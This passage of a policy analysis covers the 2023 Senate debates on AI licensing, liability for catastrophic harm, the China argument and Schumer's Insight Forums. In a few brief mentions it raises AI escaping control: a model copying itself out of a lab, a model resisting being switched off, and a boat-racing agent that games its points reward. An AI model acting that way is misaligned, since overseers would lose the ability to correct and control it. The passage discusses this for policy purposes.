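Ossoff also described a model that would help a relatively unsophisticated person make biological or other weapons of mass destruction, and that would be easy to carry around once trained. He asked how any country could police such a model without international law and an inconceivable level of internet surveillance. Hartzog agreed that there were limits to what governments could know, and feared that they would build the surveillance anyway. Smith suggested starting with like-minded governments and copying the rules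 that make banks identify their customers. Dally said that most models, even very large ones, would fit on a big USB drive, and that governments could regulate their use but would struggle to regulate their creation.

Blumenthal compared the export limits in the framework to the rules against spreading nuclear technology. Dally, whose employer Nvidia had an interest in selling chips, objected that AI had no equivalent chokepoint. If foreign buyers could not get American chips, he said, they would buy others, programmers would write software for those, and the United States would lose its lead. Smith answered that a company should be willing to lose a sale to prevent abuse. He favoured a combined system in which trusted companies ran American chips and models in secure data centres abroad. Blumenthal added that most AI companies rent computing power, so cloud providers also had to know who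 their customers were.

### Lawsuits and catastrophe

Hawley argued that the threat of lawsuits changes a company's behaviour before any court reaches a verdict. This works only if the company expects to pay damages roughly equal to the harm it causes, which it would not expect for very large disasters.

At $10 million a death, close to the figures federal agencies use to assess safety rules, the 300 deaths in the example come to $3 billion. A large company could pay that, but the start-up might go bankrupt. Three million deaths would come to $30 trillion, more than the American economy produced in 2023, and if everybody died, nobody could collect damages. A company with $2 billion would lose all of it in any of these disasters, so it would have the same financial reason to avoid each one.

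The legal economist Steven Shavell showed in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) that a company that cannot pay for all the harm it might cause has too little incentive to prevent that harm or to buy insurance. One remedy is to make insurance compulsory. A start-up would then need a policy before releasing its model, and that policy would in effect be a licence from a private company. An insurer with billions of dollars at stake would want to see the test results and would charge more for a riskier model. But insurers also have limited funds, and no policy could cover extinction.

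*Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by the law professor Gabriel Weil, proposes a way to deal with uninsurable harm. Weil would let courts award punitive damages, meaning payments beyond the victim's loss, when an AI system causes a smaller accident that could have been a catastrophe. This would make the company pay in advance for the catastrophic risk it imposed on others.

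For example, suppose that releasing a model with a certain flaw carries a one-in-a-million chance of a disaster costing $100 trillion and a one-in-a-thousand chance of a smaller accident that a court can deal with. The expected cost of the disaster is $100 million. If the company had to pay an extra $100 billion after the smaller accident, its expected extra payment would also be $100 million, so it would have a reason to spend up to that amount on making the model safe.

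Weil's proposal also has difficulties. Few companies could pay $100 billion, so it needs compulsory insurance as well. A court would have to use evidence from opposing experts to estimate the chance of an event that has never happened. The Supreme Court held in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that punitive damages of ten or more times the victim's loss will rarely be constitutional. If the small accident did $100 million of damage, this limit would usually keep the punitive award below $1 billion. And if the first serious accident is the catastrophe itself, no earlier case will have made the company pay. The framework included neither compulsory insurance nor punitive damages.

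Liability does have a practical advantage over licensing, because Congress doesn't need to decide beforehand which models are dangerous. Smith's academic with the four-purpose model could fall below every threshold and still be liable for the virus. Hartzog pointed to existing law on defective design, under which a court can examine the product itself and need not blame only the user. But an individual academic would have even less money than a start-up to pay damages.

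### Licences and catastrophe

Licensing is a more natural remedy for extinction than liability because it works in advance, but its effectiveness depends on what the licence covers. Smith's licence to deploy would suit the start-up in the example, whose model did no harm until customers could use it. It would come too late for a model that copied itself out of the laboratory during training or was stolen before release. To prevent these, the regulator would need power over training. Altman's licence for any effort above a certain scale might have given it that power, while Smith proposed only notice that training had begun.

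Another objection is that licences protect the companies that already have them. Microsoft can afford lawyers and auditors more easily than a start-up can, and Smith himself warned against a licence so hard to get that only a few big companies could obtain it. Dally wanted academics and entrepreneurs to be able to release models without huge barriers. Supporters can reply that a high threshold would exempt nearly all academics and entrepreneurs. In 2023 very few companies could build a model like GPT-4, so the leaders would have borne the cost first. As computing became cheaper, more developers would cross the threshold unless the regulator raised it. But Altman had argued in May that better methods were a reason to lower it.

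Open models are harder to license because nobody can recall them after release. The regulator would have to make the right decision beforehand, and a cautious one might refuse models that would have done much more good than harm. Smith said Microsoft was trying to build safety controls into its data centres so that open models could run there without helping anyone make a weapon. Those controls would not affect a copy on somebody's own computer.

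The missing threshold is easier to handle than Ossoff's questions suggested. Congress can state a purpose and leave the details to an agency, or it can write the first criteria into the statute and let the agency adjust them, as the Center for AI Policy wanted for this licence. Either way, Congress has to specify which risks the agency should address. An agency told to prevent mass-casualty weapons and loss of control would choose different tests from one told to protect privacy and civil rights. The framework gave GPT-4 and facial recognition as examples and left that choice for the bill.

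## The China argument in the Senate's defence and intelligence hearings of 2023

The Senate committees that oversee the armed forces and the intelligence agencies also held hearings on AI in 2023. Nearly everyone who spoke at them wanted the United States to stay ahead of China, but senators used this aim to support four different conclusions. The table lists each conclusion, a senator who argued for it, and the assumption behind it.

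| Conclusion | Senator | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| The United States should not pause AI development | Mike Rounds | Rivals would keep going and could overtake it |
| Congress should hold off on regulating AI | Ted Cruz | New rules would slow American companies enough to let China pass them |
| The United States should restrict what China can buy and make more chips at home | John Cornyn | China needs American technology and money, and cannot soon replace them |
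| The United States should write rules of its own | Michael Bennet | Other countries would choose AI built on democratic values |

### Against a pause

The Armed Services Committee's cybersecurity subcommittee met on 19 April, four weeks after the date of the pause letter and almost four weeks before Altman testified. Joe Manchin, a West Virginia Democrat, chaired the session, published as *Hearing to Receive Testimony on the State of Artificial Intelligence* (Senate Armed Services Committee, 2023). The witnesses were Jason Matheny, president of the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that does much of its work for the Pentagon; Shyam Sankar of Palantir, which sells software to the military; and Josh Lospinoso of Shift5, which works on the security of weapons systems.

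Rounds, a South Dakota Republican who later helped run the AI Insight Forums, brought up the letter. He said its signatories had cited a risk to society, but he saw a greater risk in "taking a pause while our near-peer competitors leap ahead of us". He expected AI to decide all future competition between great powers. He asked whether anyone could expect other countries to pause too, and what would happen if America slowed while Congress debated policy.

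All three witnesses opposed a pause. Matheny thought a verifiable international agreement was "close to impossible", and he did not know how democracies would use the time. Sankar asked "what is going to be different in five months and 29 days", apart from the advantage America would have given away. Lospinoso expected adversaries to carry on during a pause, so the United States would lose both its influence over ethical standards and its lead in military and cybersecurity applications.

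The letter covered only systems more powerful than GPT-4, so it would not have affected most of the applications Lospinoso mentioned. Six months was also a short time for a rival to overtake the United States, if Chinese language models were as far behind as the Intelligence Committee heard in September. Sankar's objection is harder to answer. If nobody knew what the pause was for, governments might keep extending it, and enough extensions would erase any lead.

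Later in the hearing, Matheny used the same rivalry to argue for a pause. He feared that somebody would use AI to develop cyber and biological weapons that had no reliable defence. He thought these would most likely come from a model stolen from the United States or built with American chips, so the best argument for pausing was that American laboratories needed to improve their security first. If a rival can steal each new model, American progress also helps the rival. The transcript then records technical problems. Manchin next asked about the Pentagon's data, and no senator returned to the argument.

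Eric Schmitt, a Missouri Republican, said the country had "a tiger by the tail" and that "There is not going to be a pause." He thought the only choice was whether to lead. But he then asked the witnesses how the government should regulate AI to limit the harm, so his argument against a pause did not extend to regulation.

### Against regulation

Ted Cruz of Texas, the senior Republican on the Commerce Committee, opposed new rules. In a written statement to the committee's subcommittee hearing on 12 September, published in the press release *Sen. Cruz* (Senate Commerce Committee), he objected to "Terminator-style fearmongering" about AI that builds weapons of mass destruction or becomes sentient and destroys humanity. He wrote that AI was computer code, "not a murderous robot". He complained that the Biden administration and some of his colleagues had used such scenarios to justify licensing,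 a new agency and compulsory impact assessments.

His alternative was "let's pause before we regulate". He wanted Congress first to work out which existing laws already applied, such as those on credit reporting and civil rights, and enforce them as written. He warned against any regime that "slows down innovation and lets China get ahead of us". His main evidence was that both parties had chosen not to regulate the internet heavily in the 1990s, and America now had the world's most successful internet companies.

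Durbin had cited the same choice in May as the cause of child exploitation and online drug sales, so the precedent supports Cruz only on commercial success. It is also little evidence of how much a particular rule would slow anyone down. Cruz treated two different proposals as one threat. An impact assessment for every AI system would burden thousands of companies, while Altman's licence would have applied to a handful of them, and only when they built something more powerful than the models of 2023.

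After a classified briefing on AI, Cruz told Fox News that the technology would "certainly" need a regulatory framework over the coming decades, but that Congress did not yet have "the barest modicum of understanding". He said that letting China take the lead through overly strict rules would be "a generational mistake". In an interview that autumn, he objected specifically to making companies get approval before they release something new, according to Akin's *Sen. Ted Cruz (R-TX) Calls for US Leadership on AI* (2023). His view that Congress knew too little to judge the risks supports leaving that judgement to experts, as the advocates of an agency wanted, at least as strongly as it supports going without it.

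Marco Rubio of Florida, the senior Republican on the Senate Intelligence Committee, gave a military version of the argument at the committee's hearing on 19 September. The witnesses were Yann LeCun of Meta; Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University who studies Chinese AI; and Benjamin Jensen, who teaches at the Marine Corps University. According to the hearing record, *Advancing Intelligence in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (Senate Intelligence Committee, 2024), Rubio imagined a war against an enemy with an "AI general" that made fast and precise decisions. He asked whether the United States could risk keeping laws that held back its own machines, and called this the most troubling question of all. He also said that keeping the limits "may still be the right thing to do".

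Rubio's question was mostly about how governments use AI in war. Congress could license private developers and still let the Pentagon use any AI it liked, so his worry is a reason to oppose licensing only if licensing would delay models the Pentagon needs.

Jensen doubted that speed was such an advantage. He had run war games for a defence agency on a future version of the Cuban missile crisis, and found that players tended to move faster when doing so was not better. He said the hotline between Washington and Moscow used a teleprinter rather than a telephone because writing makes leaders slow down and think.

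Jon Ossoff also worried about restraint, though he did not mention China. He asked Ding whether a country should spread AI as fast as possible or at an ideal rate. Ding said rules might slow the spread at first, but sensible ones would bring it closer to the ideal rate in the long run, because an unsafe technology can provoke a backlash. Ossoff then said the conversation gave a little too much weight to risk and might unduly hold back useful technology.

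### Holding China back

Cornyn, a Texas Republican, asked how well the government was "slowing down our principal competitor while we try to run faster". He said American investors had supplied about $40 billion, or 37 percent, of the capital that Chinese AI companies raised between 2015 and 2021. The figure came from Georgetown University's CSET, which had counted the full value of deals that included American investors and did not know how much of the money was American. Cornyn and Bob Casey, a Pennsylvania Democrat, wanted to require investors to disclose such deals. Ding supported disclosure, but pointed out that some of the profits of China's technology giants come back to American investors.

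James Lankford, an Oklahoma Republican, was more concerned about shared research. He said Google and Microsoft had research centres in China, and Alibaba, a Chinese company, offered Meta's Llama 2 model on its cloud service. LeCun said Alibaba offered the model only outside China, and that Meta did not operate in China. Ding preferred an open economy, which accepts some leaks because foreign partners help its companies move faster, to a "Fortress America" that lets no secrets out. The United States had once restricted satellite technology, but later relaxed the controls because China was buying parts from Europe.

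Lankford answered that satellites were already a finished technology, whereas in a field that was still developing, a research partner would get each discovery almost as soon as the Americans did. Bennet agreed, and said China had been able to build a space programme close to America's, or even better, without paying the full cost of developing it, because there had been no export controls and no protection for intellectual property.

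The case for export controls was clearest for chips. In October 2022 the Commerce Department had restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. In his written testimony, *National security and economic competitiveness implications of AI*, Ding (2023) reported that he and a colleague had found 17 Chinese language models trained on Nvidia chips and only three trained on Chinese ones. Chinese developers had no comparable supplier to turn to in 2023. Ding's count is evidence against the claim Nvidia's chief scientist had made a week earlier, that AI has no chokepoint because foreign buyers would go elsewhere.

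Chinese companies could still legally rent the restricted chips from American cloud companies such as Amazon and Microsoft. In April, Matheny had suggested that the Pentagon use its contracts with cloud companies to make them check the identity of every customer who wanted to train a large model. He also wanted the government to use the Defense Production Act, a law from the Korean War, to make companies report large computing clusters and training runs. His longer-term ideas included controls inside the chips that would stop anyone from training a large model without safeguards.

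The other half of the policy was to make more chips at home. In 2020 Cornyn and Mark Warner, the Virginia Democrat who chaired the Intelligence Committee, introduced a bill to subsidise American chip factories, and in 2022 Congress approved about $52 billion for the industry. But factories take years to build. The South China Morning Post's *China's adoption of AI isn't as great as Washington fears* quoted Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo as saying "I know that we are vulnerable" because the country could not yet make leading-edge chips at scale.

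Moving faster also required talented scientists, and Matheny complained that America attracted them from around the world but often did not let them stay. Rounds agreed, and asked what the world would be like if America had turned away Albert Einstein.

Witnesses disagreed most about models that anyone can download. LeCun said open sharing was the fastest way to make progress, and so to stay ahead of adversaries. Warner thought published models helped foreign armies and spies as much as American start-ups. Matheny wanted the government to be able to forbid developers from freely sharing models above a certain size and capability, including with competitors. Ding agreed with LeCun about basic infrastructure, but for powerful models he preferred OpenAI's approach of keeping the model on its own computers, which let the company shut out developers in China. LeCun's employer had based its AI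 strategy on open models, but that doesn't affect his point about speed, which depends on Americans making better use of a published model than the Chinese do. Ding thought they would.

### For American rules

Toward the end of the September hearing, Bennet said the discussion had been about who would win a race, but he was more interested in where the race ended. He wanted AI that reflected freedom, rights and free speech, so that the rest of the world would have an alternative to an authoritarian government's version. He suspected this had "a lot less to do with some sort of race with China" than with how America introduced the technology at home. He had already proposed a commission to regulate digital platforms, and said AI's introduction would have to be very different from social media's.

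Matheny had made a similar case to Rounds in April. He wanted democracies to keep the lead, and thought strong safety rules would help because allies were looking to Washington for guidance. In answer to Manchin's first question, he asked for "a licensing regime", before Altman recommended licensing to senators. At the end of the hearing, he compared AI systems to co-pilots in training, who should have to earn a pilot's licence.

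Manchin was receptive. He compared AI to the early internet, where he thought Congress had made many mistakes, and asked the witnesses to send legislative proposals within 30 to 60 days. He wanted guardrails that would prevent misuse and still let America "be superior in this".

However, a model can have democratic values without being under human control. A model trained in California could respect free speech and still resist being switched off, and Bennet's argument gives no reason to test for that. Amodei gave a reason for such testing in July, when he argued that a lead over China would give the government time to impose strict standards at home. No senator made that argument at either of these hearings.

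### How far behind China was

The four conclusions depend on assumptions about the size of China's disadvantage, and Ding was the witness who had measured it. He quoted an essay in which he, Helen Toner and Jenny Xiao had written that Chinese language models trailed their international competitors by "years, not months". Chinese developers relied on Western companies for new approaches, worked under censorship, and lacked advanced chips and high-quality Chinese text. He told the senators that ChatGPT did better than Chinese models even on questions asked in Chinese.

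His larger argument was that Washington measured the wrong thing. Analysts counted patents, papers and research spending, which show how well a country invents. For economic growth, Ding thought it mattered more how well a country spreads an invention through its economy. He sorted the indicators in a standard international index into these two groups and averaged each country's world rankings:

| Average world ranking, 2020 | United States | China |
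|---|---|---|
| Inventing new technology | 11.9 | 13.8 |
| Spreading technology through the economy | 26.9 | 47.2 |

Ding argued that China was nearly level with the United States at inventing new technology but far behind at spreading its use. He also counted 29 Chinese universities and 159 American ones with at least one researcher who had published at a leading AI conference. He recalled that in 1969, when most people thought the Soviet Union was catching up in technology, the CIA had correctly judged that it was falling further behind.

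He concluded that senators should "keep calm" and that claims that American regulation would let China race ahead "do not hold water". Cruz had made such a claim to another committee a week earlier.

Some of Ding's figures were several years old, a long time in this field. He also wrote that his testimony was mainly about economic competition and had less bearing on military power, where being first may count for more. Rounds and Rubio, however, were thinking about war. In April, Rounds had asked about drones used in the 2020 war between Armenia and Azerbaijan, which he said had chosen their own targets, and the witnesses agreed. When he raised the same war in September, Ding said that as far as he knew such weapons did not use the latest methods, and that no leading military had yet deployed those methods at scale.

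The gap in models later narrowed. In March 2025 the Armed Services subcommittee heard that China had drawn level in algorithms and moved ahead in data, while America still led in computing power, according to Nimitz Tech's *Hearing 3-25-25* (2025). By late 2026 the best Chinese models were only months behind the leading American ones. Congress had passed no licensing law in the meantime, so licensing cannot explain China's gains. The chip controls did not prevent those gains, though the gap might have narrowed faster without them.

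A six-month pause would have erased a quarter of the United States' lead when that lead was two years, but could erase all of a six-month lead. Rounds's objection to a pause was therefore weaker when he made it than it would be in 2026.

### What China required of its own companies

Rounds said that America's rivals seemed much less concerned about the ethics of AI, and Rubio feared an adversary that placed no limits on itself. But China regulated chatbots before the United States did. Its *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services* took effect on 15 August 2023, five weeks before Rubio spoke.

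The measures required companies to uphold "core socialist values" and to prevent their systems from producing material inciting people to overthrow the state. Companies also had to use lawfully obtained training data, act against discrimination, protect users' personal information and label generated images and video. A service that could influence public opinion had to pass a security assessment and register its algorithm with the government. In practice, a company needed official approval to open a chatbot to the public. Baidu released its chatbot, Ernie Bot, at the end of August after getting that approval.

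China had adopted something close to a licence while Cruz was warning that a licence would give China the lead. But the Chinese rules did not apply to research or to systems that a company kept from the public, so they put no limit on the army and little on what a laboratory could train. They also dealt much more with political control than with catastrophe. An American licence for training dangerous models would have restricted work that the Chinese rules did not, and to that extent the concern about one-sided limits was reasonable.

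Witnesses drew opposite lessons from the censorship. Sankar, referring to an earlier draft, feared that models with socialist characteristics would become the world's standard. Jensen thought the need to conform made authoritarian governments "rigid, brittle, and closed to new information", and called their fear of open debate an opportunity for America. Ding's comparison of models supported Jensen in 2023, but China's later progress suggests that censorship was a smaller handicap than Jensen hoped.

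### Whether the warnings encouraged a race

Warning that AI could kill everyone can have the opposite of its intended effect. The warning implies that AI is extremely powerful, and a senator who accepts this may conclude that America has to get it before China does. Schmitt came closest to reasoning this way. He called AI "really scary" and said that the military had to take part because it was "do or die". But he feared a Communist government using AI to control information, along with AI's effects on American society. He did not mention extinction or machines escaping control.

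The China argument was also much older than the warnings of 2023. Cruz wrote that he had cautioned against giving up the lead to China since 2016, when he held what he called the first congressional hearing on AI. Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in a defence law for 2019. The commission's *Final Report* (2021) warned that China could surpass the United States within a decade, and recommended staying at least two generations ahead in chips. Lospinoso repeated the warning to the subcommittee. Ding thought the commission had overrated China by relying on research papers and investment in start-ups, but senators had plainly listened to the commission. Manchin said that Congress had already enacted many of its recommendations.

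The chip controls of October 2022 came almost eight weeks before ChatGPT's release. Manchin's subcommittee had held a hearing on AI in cyberspace in May 2022 (*Hearing to Receive Testimony on Artificial Intelligence Applications to Operations in Cyberspace*, Senate Armed Services Committee, 2022). *TikTok, COVID, and Chips* (Defense One, 2023) reports that China took up most of the Intelligence Committee's 2023 annual hearing on threats to the country, despite the war in Ukraine. That hearing took place two weeks before the date of the pause letter. On the day Altman testified, four of the senators who questioned him, Durbin, Coons, Graham and Kennedy, also attended an Appropriations hearing on competition with China (*Security, Competitiveness, and the Path Ahead for the U.S.-China Relationship*, Senate Appropriations Committee, 2023).

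The pause letter gave Rounds an occasion to make the argument, but he already had reasons for it, including the commission's classified findings, which he had read. Manchin said the commission's work and the sudden success of ChatGPT had "reinforced our instincts" about AI's importance. ChatGPT would have impressed senators even without warnings about extinction.

The people who argued hardest for speed did not fear catastrophe. Cruz ridiculed the fear, and LeCun, who wanted to make progress as fast as possible, told the Intelligence Committee that human-level AI was still out of reach. Matheny and Amodei took the danger seriously, and both wanted a lead over China and strict rules at home.

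In one exchange in September, Warner moved from the loss of control over AI to its regulation. Ding described an experiment in which programmers trained an AI system to race a boat in a video game. They rewarded it for points, and it learned to collect them by crashing instead of finishing the course. Warner said this was one step away from HAL, the murderous computer in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*. He asked whether the public should trust companies to test their own models. Ding said that companies should not be the only check, and Jensen suggested something like the Food and Drug Administration for AI.

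Matheny and Amodei may still have helped the race argument indirectly. They gave senators a safety reason to support export controls, which many already wanted for the sake of competition, and senators could support the controls without accepting the rules proposed alongside them. In September, Cornyn, Lankford and Bennet all asked about keeping technology or money from China, but none cited biological weapons or loss of control as a reason.

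## Schumer's framework and the first seven AI Insight Forums, June to November 2023

While the committees debated licences, lawsuits and China, Chuck Schumer sought broad AI legislation that both parties could support. He presented his plan, the SAFE Innovation Framework, on 21 June 2023 at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. He worked with Mike Rounds, Todd Young and Martin Heinrich, the three senators who later ran the forums with him. The framework listed priorities that Schumer expected the committees to turn into bills.

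### What SAFE stood for

The prepared text of the speech, Senate Democrats' *Majority Leader Schumer Delivers Remarks To Launch SAFE Innovation Framework*, explains the four letters:

- S was for security. Schumer wanted to keep hostile governments and criminals from misusing American AI, keep the country in the lead, and protect workers whose jobs AI might take.
- A was for accountability. His examples were companies that track children, exploit people with addictions, hire with racial bias or use artists' work without paying them.
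- F was for foundations, by which he meant democracy. He feared fabricated campaign footage, and warned that the Chinese Communist Party could "set the rules of the game for AI" if America did not.
- E was for explainability. A user should be able to learn, in simple terms, why a system gave one answer and not another.

Schumer said that "innovation must be our north star" and treated safety as a condition for it. He argued that if people thought AI lacked adequate guardrails, their distrust would slow or stop progress. That is a reason to make AI safe enough to keep the public's confidence, but preventing a catastrophe may take more, because people can trust a dangerous product. A month later, Bengio put safety ahead of innovation when he asked for bans on powerful systems that nobody had convincingly shown to be safe.

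Schumer listed four dangers near the start of the speech, the last of which was "the risk of being unable to manage this technology altogether". He also set aside one future meeting for "guarding against doomsday scenarios". But none of the four parts of his SAFE framework covered AI escaping its makers' control. Under security he spoke of foreign enemies, domestic criminals and unemployment. He did not propose a licence, and he mentioned liability only as a topic for a later meeting.

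Schumer called explainability perhaps the most important issue, since even experts often could not say why a model produced a given answer. Stuart Russell had a related worry, that nobody can look inside a language model to find out what goals it has picked up. Schumer's remedy, a duty to explain individual answers to users, would not have resolved this worry. A company could meet that duty without knowing the model's goals, and a model can give a plausible but false explanation of its answer.

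Towards the end Schumer addressed people who wanted to stop AI development. He said he knew of no other time in history when humanity had "mastered new innovations only for us to turn back". This claim was too strong, since the United States renounced biological weapons in 1969, and in 1974 biologists halted some gene-splicing experiments until they had agreed on safety rules.

### Forums instead of hearings

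Schumer thought ordinary hearings were too slow and scattered for AI, with each senator asking about a different subject for five minutes at a time. He wanted experts who disagreed to sit at one table and do "years of work in a matter of months". According to VentureBeat, he said the senators would "just listen". Committees would still hold hearings and write the bills.

The forums gave each expert less time than a hearing did. At the hearing with Altman on 16 May, three witnesses shared almost three hours. At the first forum, on 13 September, 22 guests shared about six hours, and at the second, 21 guests shared three. Some of the 16 guests at a two-hour session on 1 November told Tech Policy Press that they felt rushed. But the forums brought in a wider range of people, who could argue with one another directly. More than 60 senators attended the first forum, compared with 13 at the Altman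 hearing.

### The forum of 13 September

The guests that day included Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Sundar Pichai of Google, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Bill Gates and Altman. CDIA, a trade association, also lists Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. Critics of the industry included Maya Wiley, who led a coalition of civil rights groups, Rumman Chowdhury of the nonprofit Humane Intelligence, and Deborah Raji, a Berkeley researcher who studies algorithmic bias. Raji was the only academic, according to *Chuck Schumer says he asked Musk, Gates and others* (Jalonick and O'Brien, 2023). Each guest had three minutes to speak on any topic, and Schumer and Rounds then led a discussion.

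Musk and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, both raised existential risk. *Elon Musk tells senators AI is a double-edged sword* (Edgerton, 2023) relied on one unnamed person in the room for the details. According to that person, Musk told senators not to worry about self-driving cars but about "deeper AI", running in data centres large enough to be visible from space. Musk's company sells driver-assistance software, so he had a commercial interest in the first half of this advice. He also said he had raised the risks of superintelligence with senior officials in China.

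Outside, Musk told reporters that the chance of AI killing everyone was low but "above zero", according to SiliconANGLE's *Musk says AI could 'kill us all'* (2023). He wanted a "referee" and compared AI regulation to seat belts, which carmakers had long resisted despite data showing that they saved lives. Although he had signed the pause letter in March, he suggested moving gradually, starting with a group to study the situation, then proposing rules, hearing the industry's objections and eventually reaching a consensus.

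Senators left talking mostly about how fast government should act. Gary Peters of Michigan, who chaired the Homeland Security Committee, said government had to move much faster than it ever had, and Maria Cantwell of Washington, who chaired the Commerce Committee, thought Congress could pass AI legislation within a year, according to Axios (2023). Young wanted Congress to act, but no more boldly "than the circumstances require". Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, had expected "a nothingburger" but said she had learned a lot.

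Schumer reported the warnings about catastrophe most directly. In Senate Democrats' *Majority Leader Schumer Delivers Remarks*, he twice said that government guardrails should address even the "doomsday scenarios" that guests had described. Both times he listed these scenarios last, after bias and jobs.

### Every hand raised

Schumer asked everyone at the table whether government needed to play a role in regulating AI, and they all raised their hands. Elizabeth Warren, who disliked the meeting, confirmed that they agreed, according to Fox News' *Warren blasts closed-door Senate AI meeting, calls for immediate regulation*.

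The guests did not agree on how to regulate AI. Arvind Krishna of IBM opposed the leading proposal, licensing, which other companies favoured. Some guests wanted a new agency, and others wanted to use existing bodies such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Zuckerberg wanted American companies to set the standard by working with their government. Asked about the Blumenthal and Hawley framework, Schumer said that people had mentioned licensing and testing but "no consensus emerged yet", according to Roll Call's *There's consensus, not details, on AI regulation, Schumer says* (2023).

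The agreement was so loose that Musk and Rounds used the word "referee" for different kinds of body. Musk used it when he called for regulation, and said afterwards that he thought a regulatory agency was likely. In October Rounds also wanted a "good referee", modelled on the American Society for Testing and Materials, which publishes technical standards that companies follow voluntarily. He hoped a similar body would advise federal agencies. It would have had no power to penalise companies, though Musk's referee presumably would have.

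By late November Young was "frankly a little surprised" at how little the participants had disagreed. One reason may be that nobody had asked them to choose between two legislative texts. That autumn the four hosts introduced a bill, the Artificial Intelligence Advancement Act. It would pay people who find flaws in AI systems and require reports on data sharing, finance and military uses, but it would not require licences or create a right to sue.

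In June Schumer said legislation would take months, not weeks or years. He repeated this on 13 September, adding that the European Union "went too fast", and again on 29 November after the seventh forum. Axios (2023) wrote in December that people were "not that much closer" to knowing how Congress would handle AI than they had been six months earlier.

### The dispute over closed doors

Josh Hawley refused to attend the first forum, which he called a "giant cocktail party for big tech". His description of it as "the biggest gathering of monopolists since the Gilded Age" appeared in the headline of Confino (2023), *As Musk and Zuckerberg visit the Senate to advise on AI policy*. Hawley objected to both the secrecy and the guests. He said the senators were inviting monopolists to advise Congress on how to help them make more money, and he told Raw Story that the format suggested their opinions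 were "somehow privileged".

Warren attended, but complained that as a senator she did not get to ask questions. Senators could submit questions in writing, according to NBC News' *Senators voice skepticism about Schumer's AI summit*, but could not press a guest who avoided the point. Warren told the Washington Examiner that if billionaires wanted to lobby for rules that protected their near-monopolies, they could do it in public. Marsha Blackburn agreed that the public deserved transparency.

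Lindsey Graham also stayed away. He compared the forum to solving alcohol problems by meeting with beer distributors, according to Communications Daily's *Schumer's AI Forum Divides Republicans* (2023). Marco Rubio was not surprised that the heads of big companies favoured regulation, "because they're the only ones who can afford to deal with regulators". He also objected to licensing because the American government would have no control over companies using AI in China or India and could put American companies at a disadvantage. A licensing requirement could cover foreign models sold in the United States, but it could not stop foreign companies from using unlicensed models at home.

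By then Hawley, Blumenthal, Graham and Warren had put licensing into a bill or a published framework. Three of them were now attacking the meeting meant to produce a consensus. Hawley still told Communications Daily that a licensing regime could be "sensible" if it made a company's operations more transparent.

Schumer answered that he wanted an "unvarnished" conversation and would share some later forums with the public, according to Washington Examiner's *Schumer claims 'some consensus' on AI legislation* (2023). People can be franker in private, and in May Altman had been vague in public about his worst fear. But Musk told reporters much the same about the danger as he had reportedly told senators. There is no way to check whether anyone else spoke more freely. In June Schumer had said, "We intend to be an open process," according to a CSIS transcript (2023). The later forums were also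 closed, although Schumer's office published guests' written statements in *Statements From The Second Bipartisan Senate Forum On Artificial Intelligence*.

### Innovation, $32 billion and Max Tegmark

The forum of 24 October dealt with innovation. Schumer again asked for a show of hands, this time on whether AI innovation needed significant federal funding, and every guest again agreed, according to TIME. Unlike the earlier agreement, this one included a figure of $32 billion.

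The number had come from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Schmidt had chaired. Chowdhury told Roll Call that Schmidt proposed it at the first forum. Ylli Bajraktari, the commission's former executive director, was a guest at the second. The day after the second forum, Schumer called the number "a floor, not a ceiling" in Senate Democrats' *Majority Leader Schumer Floor Remarks*.

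The senators were less clear about whether the $32 billion was an annual figure or a total. Senate Democrats' *Majority Leader Schumer Closing Remarks At The Senate's Second AI Insight Forum* put it at $32 billion a year, excluding defence. Rounds described $8 billion in the first year, $16 billion in the second and $32 billion in the third, which adds up to $56 billion. On the Senate floor, Schumer said the spending did not have to happen all at once, which made the $32 billion sound like a total.

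Schumer used China to justify the spending. He said many speakers had warned that if China took the lead in AI, it would have the world's largest economy and spread authoritarian values. Some Republican colleagues added that America would fall behind in national security. This argument was easier for everyone to accept than one about China and regulation, because spending imposed no duty on any company.

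In *Written Statement of Dr. Max Tegmark to the AI Insight Forum* (Tegmark, 2023), Max Tegmark, whose institute had published the pause letter, divided AI into narrow systems built for one task, general systems that people can control, and superintelligent systems, which he called uncontrollable by definition. He thought the first two could deliver nearly all the benefits anyone had imagined. Companies were racing to build the third, and even if America "won" that race, he wrote, it might lose its stability, its security and "possibly even our species".

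He recommended both licences and liability:

- Developers of highly capable general models, and of narrow models for high-risk uses, would need an independent audit and a licence before deployment. They would have to prove that the system was suitable.
- Nobody would get permission even to develop an uncontrollable system until there were certain safeguards against losing control of it.
- Developers of advanced general models would be liable for harm, and Section 230 would not protect what their systems produced.
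- Buyers and renters of large amounts of computing power would have to register, as would anyone conducting a large training run.

This went further than the Blumenthal and Hawley framework, which did not require developers to prove safety. But Tegmark defined his third category by whether the finished system would be controllable. A regulator would have to predict that before deciding whether to allow a training run, and he gave no test for doing so.

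To persuade an audience interested in innovation, he argued that weak regulation can destroy an industry. After the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, he wrote, the country authorised no new nuclear plants for over 30 years. But utilities had been cancelling reactors for several years before the accident, which weakens his example. An opponent of licensing could also use it, because strict rules helped make new reactors expensive.

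According to FedScoop's *Sen. Chuck Schumer's second AI Insight Forum covers increased R&D funding* (2023), Tegmark said there was "a great unwillingness" at the meeting to discuss existential risk or AGI. He said that he alone had really raised the subject, and that another guest had said they should not talk about it. Bajraktari's summary of the meeting for FedScoop fits this account, as he mentioned funding, skilled workers and safeguards against harm to society, but not extinction.

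The silence is weak evidence that senators dismissed the danger, because a guest, not a senator, tried to close the subject, and Schumer had already planned a separate forum on doomsday scenarios. His closing remarks included a list of risks that began with job loss and ended with the risk that AI "goes off the rails altogether." But the separate forum made it easy to discuss innovation for three hours without asking whether some of it should be forbidden. Tegmark also complained that lobbyists used China to influence the debate over regulation, according to the Washington Examiner's *Organizer of AI 'pause' letter warns Congress is not moving fast enough*. He worried about Chinese military AI too, but thought superintelligence built in America deserved equal concern.

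### Liability on 8 November

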